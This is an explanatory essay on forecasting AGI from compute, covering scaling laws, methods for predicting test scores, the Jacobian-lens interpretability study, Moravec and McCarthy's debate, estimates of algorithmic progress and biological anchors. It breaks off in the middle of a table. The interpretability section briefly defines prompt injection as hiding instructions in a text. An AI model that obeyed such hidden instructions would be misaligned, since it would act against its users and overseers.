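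Some jumps have nothing to do with scoring. The deep linear networks that mathematicians can solve exactly learn the parts of a task one after another, starting with the strongest pattern in the data, and the transitions can be sharp. These jumps occur during one training run rather than between a small model and a large one, but they show that gradual adjustment of the weights can produce abrupt learning.

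A smooth scaling law doesn't rule out sudden jumps in individual abilities. Suppose a model has to learn 10,000 equally important skills, and learns each one all at once, at a different amount of compute. Each skill removes only a ten-thousandth of the reducible error, so the average error falls smoothly. Wei and Schaeffer could therefore both be right about different abilities, and the curve of average error doesn't show which abilities those are.

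### Predicting test scores

Developers have had some success predicting scores on particular tests. OpenAI used the results of models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. But another test asks whether someone made a sensible bet, regardless of whether it paid off. Earlier models did worse on this test as they got larger, so extending the trend would have predicted an even worse score for GPT-4, when in fact it did very well.

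Later work mostly predicts test scores in two steps. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues trained a series of small models and used them to predict a larger model's error on the correct answers to a test. They then used a second curve to convert that error into a score. The small models took about 1% of the compute of the larger models. On four multiple-choice tests, the predicted scores were within two percentage points of the real ones.

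In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined published data to check how general such successes are. Scores followed the simple predicted relationship in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues were more optimistic later that year, in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They argued that the two-step method is part of the trouble, since errors in the first step carry over into the second. Predicting scores directly from compute worked better on several popular tests for models of up to 17 billion weights.

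These results can all be true. Someone who keeps the training recipe fixed and chooses a well-behaved test can often predict the score of a moderately larger model. AGI forecasts need much more than that, because they cover years in which developers will change the recipe many times, and they concern abilities that nobody has written a good test for. There may also be no trend to extend if every existing model scores no better than chance.

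### What a theory of learning can predict so far

Simon and colleagues think researchers can do better than fitting curves. They call the theory they expect "learning mechanics", and they see its beginnings in five lines of work. In one, researchers study networks simple enough to solve exactly, such as the deep linear networks above.

Another line of work studies infinitely large networks to learn about real ones, much as physicists derive the gas law for infinitely many particles and then apply it to a real container. Very wide networks learn in one of two ways, depending on how strongly their output is scaled at the start. In the "lazy" way, the weights hardly move, but their tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. In the "rich" way, the weights reorganise around patterns in the data. Only rich learning produces new internal features, which practical networks must learn. Simon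 and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network of 200 neurons that has to imitate a network of three. With a small multiplier on the output, the neurons turned to line up with the three they were copying. When the multiplier was 300 times larger, they barely moved, even though the error fell.

A third line of work looks for simple laws in measurements of real networks. Scaling laws are the best known, but another is easier to explain. In a simple case, the error is a bowl of height ½sx², where x is a weight's distance from the bottom and s is the curvature. The gradient is sx, so one step of the basic training rule with step size η turns x into (1 − ηs)x. With η = 0.1 and s = 15, each step multiplies x by −0.5, and the weight settles at the bottom. With s = 21, the multiplier is −1.1, so the weight swings further out each time. The boundary is s = 2/η, which here is 20.

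This boundary also matters in real networks, whose error surfaces are far more complicated than a bowl. When researchers trained several kinds of network on the full dataset at every step, the steepest curvature rose to about 2/η and then stayed close to it. Theorists can explain fairly well why it stays there, but they have no quantitative explanation of why it rises in realistic networks.

**Choosing the step size.** The clearest practical success comes from a fourth line of work, which tries to understand the settings that developers choose before training. Developers normally find that the best step size shrinks as they make a network wider. They would then have to search for it again at full size, where every attempt is very expensive. A method called maximal update parameterisation, or μP, writes the step size as

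η = η₀ × width^c

and sets the exponent c, along with similar exponents for the starting weights, from the mathematics of infinitely wide networks. The aim is to make η₀ independent of width. In one experiment, researchers trained transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) of several widths on the same text. With the standard set-up, the best step size fell as the networks got wider. With μP it stayed nearly constant, so a developer can find it on a small, cheap model and use it on a large one.

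This is a real prediction about a network that nobody has trained yet. The theory behind it is incomplete, because it concerns infinite width and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at the widths people use. It's also unclear how much the theory was needed, since engineers might have found similar rules by experiment.

In the remaining line of work, researchers look for behaviour that many different networks share. For example, image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical images if they start from the same random noise. Language and vision models also seem to develop more similar internal patterns as they improve, though the degree of similarity depends on how it is measured. If the resemblance is real, a theory of one network should also apply to many others.

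Sceptics object that all this is a long way from a frontier language model, and Simon and colleagues largely agree. They expect that building up to language models will be "a heavy lift", and they admit that theory plays little part in daily practice. Training and applying large models, they write, "remains more alchemy than science", which is close to what Rahimi said in 2017. But they argue that partial theories can be useful long before anyone has a complete one, as μP has been. They also point out that most sciences took decades to develop, and that researchers now have far more systems to experiment on. They hope their main open problems, including how to predict scaling exponents, will be solved within the next decade.

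Even if learning mechanics succeeds, it may not give AGI forecasters what they need. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of a model's internal workings to biology, and the study of its abilities and personality to psychology. They say this last field is the farthest from learning mechanics. A mature theory might let a developer calculate a model's average error without training small models first, but someone would still have to work out which abilities a model with that error would have.

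### What researchers find inside a model

Interpretability, which that comparison likens to biology, starts from an already trained model. Amodei wrote in 2025 that because researchers don't understand models' internal mechanisms, they can't meaningfully predict harmful behaviour that developers never intended.

Amodei also gave a rough idea of how much remains to be identified. Most single neurons respond to many unrelated things, but certain combinations of neurons, which researchers call features, respond to one recognisable concept, such as musical genres that express discontent. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would make the known share about 3% at most. Features affect behaviour. When Anthropic strengthened the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model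 brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents a method for reading what a model is working on before it produces an answer. As text passes through a model, each layer updates a long list of numbers for every word fragment. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change to these numbers would affect the final layer, both at that point in the text and later on. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts to get a table of sensitivities, called a Jacobian. Multiplying the numbers in a middle layer by this table and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words that those numbers tend to make the model say. Averaging filters out words that are relevant in only one prompt.

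In one test of a method called the Jacobian lens, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detected it in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant" and changed nothing else, the answer went from 8 to 6.

They tried the same kind of replacement on 50 questions with an unspoken middle step. The replacement produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Replacing the middle step took effect in earlier layers than replacing the answer did, so the model seems to work out the animal first and then use it to get the answer. This makes it less likely that the replacement worked only because the pattern for "spider" contains some of the pattern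 for "8".

The patterns that the lens can read, which Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space, account for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's numbers, but they affect the model's answers much more than that share suggests. In another set of questions, the researchers used a different method to find the pattern for the middle step, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a larger part outside it. Replacing the part inside changed the answer as expected 61% of the time. Replacing the part outside did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers kept the change from affecting the J-space.

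The model uses the J-space for only some tasks. When Gurnee and colleagues gave it a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. When they removed the strongest J-space patterns, the model could still judge whether a review was positive and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its score on questions that required a middle step it didn't write out fell to near zero. It also did much better on school mathematics problems when it could write out its working, presumably because it then had less to hold in the J-space.

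The J-space resembles the small shared store in global workspace theory. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the finding, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), the two call it a landmark in consciousness research because it gives them a mechanism they can test directly. They also list differences between the model and the brain. The brain keeps information in its workspace through loops of activity, which a language model lacks within a single pass through its layers. People can hold only three or four things in mind, while the J-space seems to hold about 25 active word patterns, though these may amount to only six or so distinct ideas.

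Nobody at Anthropic designed the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that learning systems develop such a structure when they face the right problems. If so, training may produce other parts of intelligence before anyone understands them. But language models learn mostly from human writing, so a resemblance to human thought is weaker evidence for their view than it would be in a system trained on something else. One shared structure is also only a small part of what general intelligence requires.

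The method has serious gaps. The lens can identify only concepts that fit into a single word fragment, so "prompt injection" (a trick that hides instructions in a text) appears as two separate words. It lists the active concepts without showing how they relate, and some of its lists make no sense to the researchers. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the central results on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He writes in the same commentary as Dehaene and colleagues that the evidence for a workspace of this kind is overwhelming, but he expects the lens to miss important things and produce many false positives.

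Other gaps matter more for forecasting. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell in advance whether a new task will use the J-space. They also don't know when the J-space forms during training, whether it appears gradually or abruptly, or how it changes as models get larger. A forecaster would need all of these answers to predict the next model's reasoning ability from its workspace.

Each kind of knowledge therefore supports a different forecast:

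| What researchers have | What they can forecast with it | What they still can't forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling laws | The average error of a larger model trained by the same recipe | The abilities that come with that error, or where the curve will stop |
| Curves that link compute or error to test scores | A larger model's score on some existing tests | Scores after a change of recipe, or abilities that nobody has a test for |
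| Learning mechanics | Good training settings for a larger network, and when training will become unstable | What the network will be able to do |
| Interpretability | How one trained model's answer will often change if researchers alter a particular pattern inside it | The abilities of a model that nobody has trained yet |
| No theory of intelligence yet | Nothing | Which future system will be an AGI, and how much compute it will take |

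## How much of the distance has more computing power closed?

In 1976 Hans Moravec, a Stanford graduate student who worked on robot vision, thought AI mainly lacked computing power. John McCarthy, who was also at Stanford and had given the field its name, thought it mainly lacked ideas. Computing power has since grown by far more than the increases they were debating, so we can check some of their claims.

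In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) concluded from evolution that intelligence can't be very hard to find, and that AI researchers were making slow progress because their computers were far too weak. He described a film in which an octopus works out how to pull the cork from a bowl and reach the lobster inside. The last common ancestor of octopuses and people was something like a hydra, with a simple net of nerves, so evolution must have found this kind of problem-solving at least twice. Moravec compared AI researchers to early aircraft designers. A designer with a weak engine needs nearly perfect aerodynamics, but "with enough power anything will fly", and the designer can refine the wings afterwards.

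To estimate the shortfall, Moravec compared human vision with a PDP-10, the computer that many AI laboratories used. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated each image as a million points. He assumed that each layer of neurons applies one simple operation to the whole image, such as picking out edges. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as one such layer, and the eye handles about ten images a second, which makes 10,000 whole-image operations a second. A PDP-10 took at least 10 seconds to apply one operation to a picture of 256 by 256 points, about a sixteenth of a million, so it would need 160 seconds for a million points. The shortfall is therefore

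10,000 operations a second × 160 seconds per operation = 1.6 million

He reduced this to about 100,000, because a program could skip some operations on some parts of a picture. He separately estimated the figure for the whole brain from the number of neurons and how often they can fire, and got about a million. He also expected computing to become a thousand times cheaper within ten years, so that a machine as powerful as the brain would sell for a million dollars in about 1986.

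McCarthy replied within weeks, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, a thousand times more than Moravec had asked for. He also thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. But he conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

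McCarthy's best objection uses Moravec's own numbers. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each take 160,000 seconds, so a PDP-10 could do everything the visual system does to one picture in just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If vision lacked only computing power, he should have been able to demonstrate it, though very slowly.

A slow computer can run a finished vision program, but when Moravec wrote his essay nobody had one, and finding one takes many attempts. At two days per picture, a researcher gets fewer than 200 tries a year. On a machine a million times faster, each try takes a sixth of a second. Moravec wrote that more computing power would let researchers compare rival schemes by experiment, and that the results would often suggest improvements. This version of his argument has lasted better than his comparison with the optic nerve,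 because it explains how faster computers can help people who don't yet know what to build.

### Brain-sized hardware arrives

Moravec's date was wrong. His later figures for the growth of computing power imply an increase of about 60-fold between 1976 and 1986, not the thousandfold increase he had expected. AI programs didn't get even that increase. He says in *Power and Presence* (1998) that they ran at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) from 1960 to 1990. AI researchers used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s but $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s, so cheaper computing gave the field more computers rather than faster ones.

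Moravec made a new estimate of the brain's computing power in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), this time starting from the retina. The retina detects edges or motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the total to 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Moravec forecast that machines costing about $1,000 would reach this in the 2020s. His 1976 target was equivalent to about a million PDP-10s running at about 1 MIPS each, so the new target was a hundred times higher.

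As a check, he pointed out that Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent evidence for that fraction, and a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg disputed Moravec's estimate, objecting that the retina is too flat and highly specialised to be a good guide to the rest of the brain. He made his own estimate by counting signals between groups of neurons in the cortex, and got a figure a hundred times as high as Moravec's. Moravec thought the result of a computation matters, not how many signals the brain uses to get it.

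Moravec's hardware forecast was quite accurate. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) lists Nvidia's V100 chip, which performed about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second and cost about $10,000. If we count an arithmetic operation as an instruction, one chip matched Moravec's estimate for the brain at the start of the decade he had named, though at ten times the price he had forecast.

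Robin Hanson, another of the 1998 commentators, questioned whether hardware was what held AI back. Moravec had cited chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition as fields where progress kept pace with faster machines. Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they seemed to depend on speed. They chose problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew, and there was no particular reason to expect faster computers to solve those. He also asked whether Moravec would fire most researchers and spend their salaries on supercomputers for the rest.

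Moravec answered with a simple model. If computers doubled in power every year, a thousand researchers would have computers as powerful as the brain in year 20. Ten researchers with the same total budget would have them in year 14. But he didn't believe ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, and he accepted that computing power would stop being the bottleneck if researchers suddenly had vastly more of it. By then his views and McCarthy's were closer than in 1976, since both men thought AI needed a good deal of computing power and a good deal of research.

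### The bitter lesson

The best-known case for computing power is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. It argues that general methods that can use more computation have worked best in the long run, by a large margin. Sutton thinks researchers keep missing this because a typical project lasts only two or three years. Computing power hardly changes in that time, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. Over ten or twenty years, computing becomes far cheaper, and a simple method that can use the extra power overtakes the program built on human knowledge.

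He gives four examples. In chess, deep search beat methods that relied on human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract, and neural networks later beat the statistical methods. In vision, researchers replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes with networks that learn their own.

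These examples support Moravec more than McCarthy. By Moravec's account, chess programs went from hopeless to world champion with a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could explore. But people also had to invent the general methods, such as learning by self-play and the convolutional network, which is built on the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Sutton also chose fields in which researchers could tell which general method was working by counting wins or errors, and they have no agreed way to tell for intelligence as a whole.

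Sutton also thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop looking for simple accounts of how people think about space or objects and build only methods that can discover those contents. If he is right, developers can do without much of what people usually want from a theory of intelligence. But they would still need a reason to believe that a particular learning method can discover everything AGI requires, and four successes with different methods don't provide one.

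McCarthy's hypothetical billion PDP-10s would execute about 10¹⁵ instructions a second. Four of the roughly 25,000 chips that OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4 can together do more arithmetic operations a second than that. GPT-4 was far more capable than any AI system from 1976, but it also relied on ideas that McCarthy's contemporaries didn't have, so we can't infer from it what their ideas would have achieved with the same hardware.

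### A human upbringing in FLOP

A developer needs more computing power than it takes to run a brain-like program, because training a network takes far more computation than using it once. A fairer comparison would compare the compute used in a training run with all the computation a brain does while a person grows up.

For his report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating the brain's computing power. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second is enough to match what the brain can do, given the right software. He finds estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, a human upbringing of thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds, takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and training Grok 4, which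 Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run, took about 5 × 10²⁶.

| Brain's computing power (FLOP a second) | Human upbringing (FLOP) | Upbringings in GPT-4's training | Upbringings in Grok 4's training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 20 | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 0.2 | 5 |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |

Grok 4 passes the mark even at the top of Carlsmith's plausible range, and GPT-4 passes it at his central estimate. People don't agree that either system is an AGI. This is strong evidence against the simplest reading of Moravec, that AI will match people soon after the hardware does. Either present methods get much less out of each operation than the brain does, or the brain does far more computation than Carlsmith thinks, or both. We can't tell which from this comparison.

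The comparison is also too loose to show that more compute won't work. Evolution shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, and upbringing only completes that process, whereas a developer starts from random weights. If we counted even a small part of evolution's computation, the human total could be far higher than that of any training run so far.

The two also learn from very different material. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, three researchers at MIT, use the common rule that training compute is 6 × the number of weights × the number of word fragments in the training data. For Llama 3.1-405B, this gives about 16 trillion fragments. A person who took in 30,000 words a day for thirty years would reach about 330 million words, tens of thousands of times fewer. But unlike a language model, that person also spends those years seeing, moving and handling things.

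Chollet's idea of intelligence is close to the ability to learn a lot from limited data. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews many AI researchers, doubts that models have become much better at this. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) suggests that developers have mostly broadened and improved the data instead. If he is right, a model trained with 500 upbringings' worth of compute may know more than any person and still learn an unfamiliar job more slowly than most people.

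Operations per second also leave out memory and the speed at which data moves around a computer. Carlsmith assumes a machine has enough of both, but real machines often don't. His figure is for how much computing power would be enough, so an efficient program might need less. McCarthy's claim about the computers of 1976 therefore hasn't been refuted, though nobody has come close to showing that it's true.

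### Dividing the credit

More compute and better methods arrived together, so it takes some work to say how much each contributed. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate them statistically. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. They adjusted the scores for guessing and fitted this equation:

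ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + remainder

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score. The researchers use it because a score can't rise above 100%, so equal improvements add fewer points near the top. The period term captures methods that spread to everyone over time. The company term captures whatever makes one developer's models consistently better than other developers' models with the same compute. The remainder is specific to each model. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 30% to about 49%.

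Across all 809 models, compute accounts for only about a third of the differences in score. In their summary, Mertens and colleagues attribute 14–18% of the differences to which company built the model, although the figure reaches 34% in one of their smaller samples. Nvidia, the most efficient company, got as much from each FLOP as small developers would have got from about 61, and Microsoft was a very close second. Among models from the same company, one near the top of the range used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom.

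For the best-performing models, by contrast, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. The best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%. The best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6% and by their figures used about 5,000 times as much compute. Over the same time, shared methods improved by a factor of 7.5. When they divide the rise in log-odds among compute and the other factors, compute's contribution is larger than the whole rise, and GPT-4.5 comes out as unusually inefficient.

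That result depends on a shaky number. OpenAI hasn't said how much compute it used for GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues took their estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and it works out at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI gives 6.4 × 10²⁵, about 60 times lower. If we keep the rest of the equation and change only that figure, the division looks like this:

| Source of the change in log-odds | With the estimate Mertens and colleagues used | With Epoch AI's estimate |
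| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| The model itself | −1.3 | +0.1 |
| Total (before rounding) | +2.5 | +2.5 |

Compute is still the largest contributor, but it now explains about 60% of the rise, and GPT-4.5 no longer looks inefficient. Epoch's figure is uncertain too. Epoch labels it low-precision and seems to have inferred it from test scores, so using it to check how well compute explains test scores would be circular. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without any of the LifeArchitect estimates and found that compute remained the main driver at the frontier, but the repeat analysis left out the largest proprietary models.

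Using MMLU-Pro also limits what the study can show about intelligence. Library, the imaginary machine from earlier that stores answers and can't learn, might do very well on an exam like this. A company that trains its models on textbook-like material would look highly efficient, whether or not those models were better at anything else. On a second test, of difficult mathematics, compute still mattered most at the frontier, but shared methods had improved 11-fold and individual models differed much more. Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. They report that when these models are included, progress at the frontier depends less on training compute. Reasoning models have since taken the lead, so the 80–90% figure describes a period that had largely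 ended by the time the study appeared.

According to Transformer, xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers didn't judge it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect it lacked improvements in method that the other companies had made.

### Gains that appear only at scale

The regression assumes that a better method multiplies efficiency by the same amount at every model size, so one that makes a small model 7.5 times as efficient should do the same for a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that it fails for the most important method.

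In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that language-model training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, meaning that the same performance took about 1/22,000 of the compute. To investigate this gain, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements less than doubled efficiency on their own. Together they made the transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network most used for language before transformers. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even after adding published estimates for better data and other changes they hadn't tested, the researchers could account for a gain of only about 76 times.

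The missing gains seem to come from scale. Suppose an old method's reducible error falls as A × C^(−a), and a new method's falls as B × C^(−b), where C is compute and b is larger than a. The compute the old method needs to match the new one, divided by the compute the new one uses, is then

gain = constant × C^(b/a − 1)

If a is 0.08 and b is 0.10, the exponent is 0.25, and every ten-thousandfold increase in compute makes the new method's advantage ten times as large. The advantage grows as other people build bigger computers, even if the method's inventors do no further work.

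Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a high error to 29-fold at a lower one. They extrapolated this to a 352-fold advantage at the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. The other large gain, which they put at 3.7-fold, came from Hoffmann and colleagues' advice to train on more data for a given size of model. Everything else they included multiplies the gain by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The two large gains make up 88% of this, measured in orders of magnitude.

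The figure of 3,360 is extrapolated far beyond the experiments. The largest transformer tested had 29 million weights, while Llama 3.1-405B has about 14,000 times as many, so a small error in either exponent would change the result greatly. Few people have looked for the best way to scale up an LSTM, so the comparison may overstate the transformer's advantage. The study also stops at 2023, before reasoning models. The experiments are stronger evidence that some gains depend on scale than for any particular total.

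Even so, they undermine the idea that methods improve at a natural rate. Suppose developers train a modern transformer with more compute each year and change nothing else about it. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency seems to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer. Both figures are correct, but neither shows whether anyone has had a new idea.

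Their result also supports Moravec over McCarthy. An improvement that helps mainly large models can look minor on a small computer, and Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of methods that do worse on small models and better on large ones. Researchers with too little compute wouldn't recognise the value of such a method even if they thought of it. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that developers need to run experiments to check their methods before they commit to a long and costly training run, Transformer reports. Lee expects one Microsoft site to have enough capacity for more than 225 training runs of GPT-4's size every month by the end of 2027. Some of that kind of capacity will go into finding better methods, and a statistical study would then count those methods as progress from ideas, even though finding them took computing power.

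### How fast do methods improve?

Forecasters often use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods. They need a yearly rate for the efficiency gains, and published rates differ widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several, including Ho and colleagues' estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a much faster rate by looking for newer models that match an older model's abilities with less compute.

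| What researchers measured | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language-model training, 2012–2023 (Ho and colleagues) | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Language-model training, rebuilt from experiments (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.1-fold | Not comparable |
| Price of running models at a fixed test score, after removing cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
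| Shared methods on MMLU-Pro (Mertens and colleagues, converted to a yearly rate) | About 3.5-fold | Not comparable |
| Direct comparison of newer and older models (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | About 10-fold | 2 to 400 |

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* calls its own direct comparison quite unreliable because it rests on very few models. The other central estimates are much closer together, at roughly two- to fourfold a year, but their wide ranges make this agreement less reassuring. The differences between estimates also compound. If training compute grows fivefold a year for three years, effective compute rises about 1,200-fold with methods improving 2.1-fold a year, and 125,000-fold with methods improving tenfold a year.

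These rates may not measure ideas at all. Most researchers calculate them by estimating how much of the improvement came from compute and crediting methods with the rest, but some of the rest may come from better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the improvements in training text since 2019 with the improvements in the model itself since GPT-2. Taken at face value, their result implies that most of the progress came from the text, though they call that reading naive. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that better data may explain most of the gain, and that relaxing some common assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

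The distinction matters because ideas and data may run out at different times. Developers can filter the web more carefully, but each improvement leaves less rubbish to remove. A forecaster who extends a rate of algorithmic progress for ten years assumes that whatever produced it will continue, but nobody can yet say with much confidence what produced it.

### Past progress and remaining distance

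The 80–90% figure is not evidence that compute has closed most of the distance to AGI, or that it will close most of what remains.

In the regression, a tenfold increase in compute and a tenfold gain in efficiency have the same effect. Compute accounts for most of the improvement at the frontier because, by Mertens and colleagues' figures, it grew 5,000-fold while shared methods improved 7.5-fold. Its percentage share therefore reflects what developers happened to change in those years. If every developer had used the same amount of compute, it would have explained none of the differences between models, even though every model would still have needed it.

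It is also impossible to divide the credit cleanly between compute and algorithms when one makes the other more valuable. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that a developer with 2023's compute who went back to LSTMs would lose a 352-fold gain. A developer who kept the transformer but went back to a tiny computer would also lose most of that gain.

The other difficulty would remain even if the division were perfect. Suppose Library's developers raise its score on the ten-ability test from 20% to 50% by adding storage. Storage then explains all of its progress, but stored answers will never supply the five abilities on which Library scores zero. The score could therefore rise in a straight line as the developers add storage, and then stop rising.

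Language models may not be like Library. Their training has produced abilities that nobody designed, so more compute could supply much of what they still lack. The last necessary idea may even be in use already, with only scale missing. In that case, compute will close all of the remaining distance, even if it accounts for little of the progress so far. However, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival company, regards 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expects another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

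McCarthy's doubt about the ideas of 1976 therefore applies to the ideas of 2026 too. But hardware is a weaker excuse than it was when Moravec wrote. He could blame slow progress on computers that were a million times less powerful than the brain, and by his later estimate a single chip closed that gap several years ago.

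## Can a date be forecast from computing power without a theory of intelligence?

A graph of computing power can show when developers will be able to afford a training run of a given size. To forecast a date for AGI from this, a forecaster also has to know how large a run AGI needs, and no theory of intelligence provides that number. Most forecasters who use this method have based their estimate on biology.

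In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue with imaginary versions of several forecasters, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on the computing power available over time, how fast people learn about cognition and algorithms, and how much computing power it takes to build AGI at each level of that knowledge. He writes that "we know almost nothing" about the last of these. Knowledge is also much harder to measure than computing power, which is easy to graph.

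His three factors amount to a rule:

AGI arrives in the first year t in which C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

- C(t) is the compute that a developer can put into building one system in year t.
- K(t) is what people know about cognition and algorithms in that year.
- R is the compute requirement, which falls as K grows.

R can be enormous when K is small. A program could play perfect Go by searching every possible game, but it would need far more computing power than exists. At the other extreme, Yudkowsky is confident that someone who really understood cognition could build a mind as powerful as a human one with fewer operations a second than the brain uses. His main reason is that neurons are slow. Most fire well under 200 times a second, so anything a person does in an instant takes the brain at most about 100 steps in a row, and the brain compensates by running huge numbers of neurons at once. A chip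 can do a billion steps one after another, and some problems take much less computation to solve that way. He adds that the brain's computation is about half a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows, but this is weaker evidence because a brain could waste energy without wasting operations.

Knowing how fast R falls doesn't help much if nobody knows its starting value. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a joke law: every 18 months, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing the minimum IQ today.

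Hans Moravec assumed a value for R in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He expected supercomputers to reach 10 trillion operations a second, his estimate for the brain, by about 2010, and human-level AI to arrive at about the same time. According to Yudkowsky, supercomputers reached that speed in 2008. The imaginary Moravec in the dialogue defends the date by saying that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift it by only about seven years. His arithmetic is right, but it doesn't cover errors larger than the ones he has considered.

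### How biological anchors fill in the rule

The most influential attempt to estimate all three factors is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. She forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Scott Alexander, whose essay *Biological Anchors* (2022) explains the report step by step, thinks such AI would probably have to be about as smart as people, though it isn't quite the same as AGI.

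Cotra estimated R for the methods of 2020 in six ways and gave each a weight:

| Anchor | What it measures | Compute requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks that take minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
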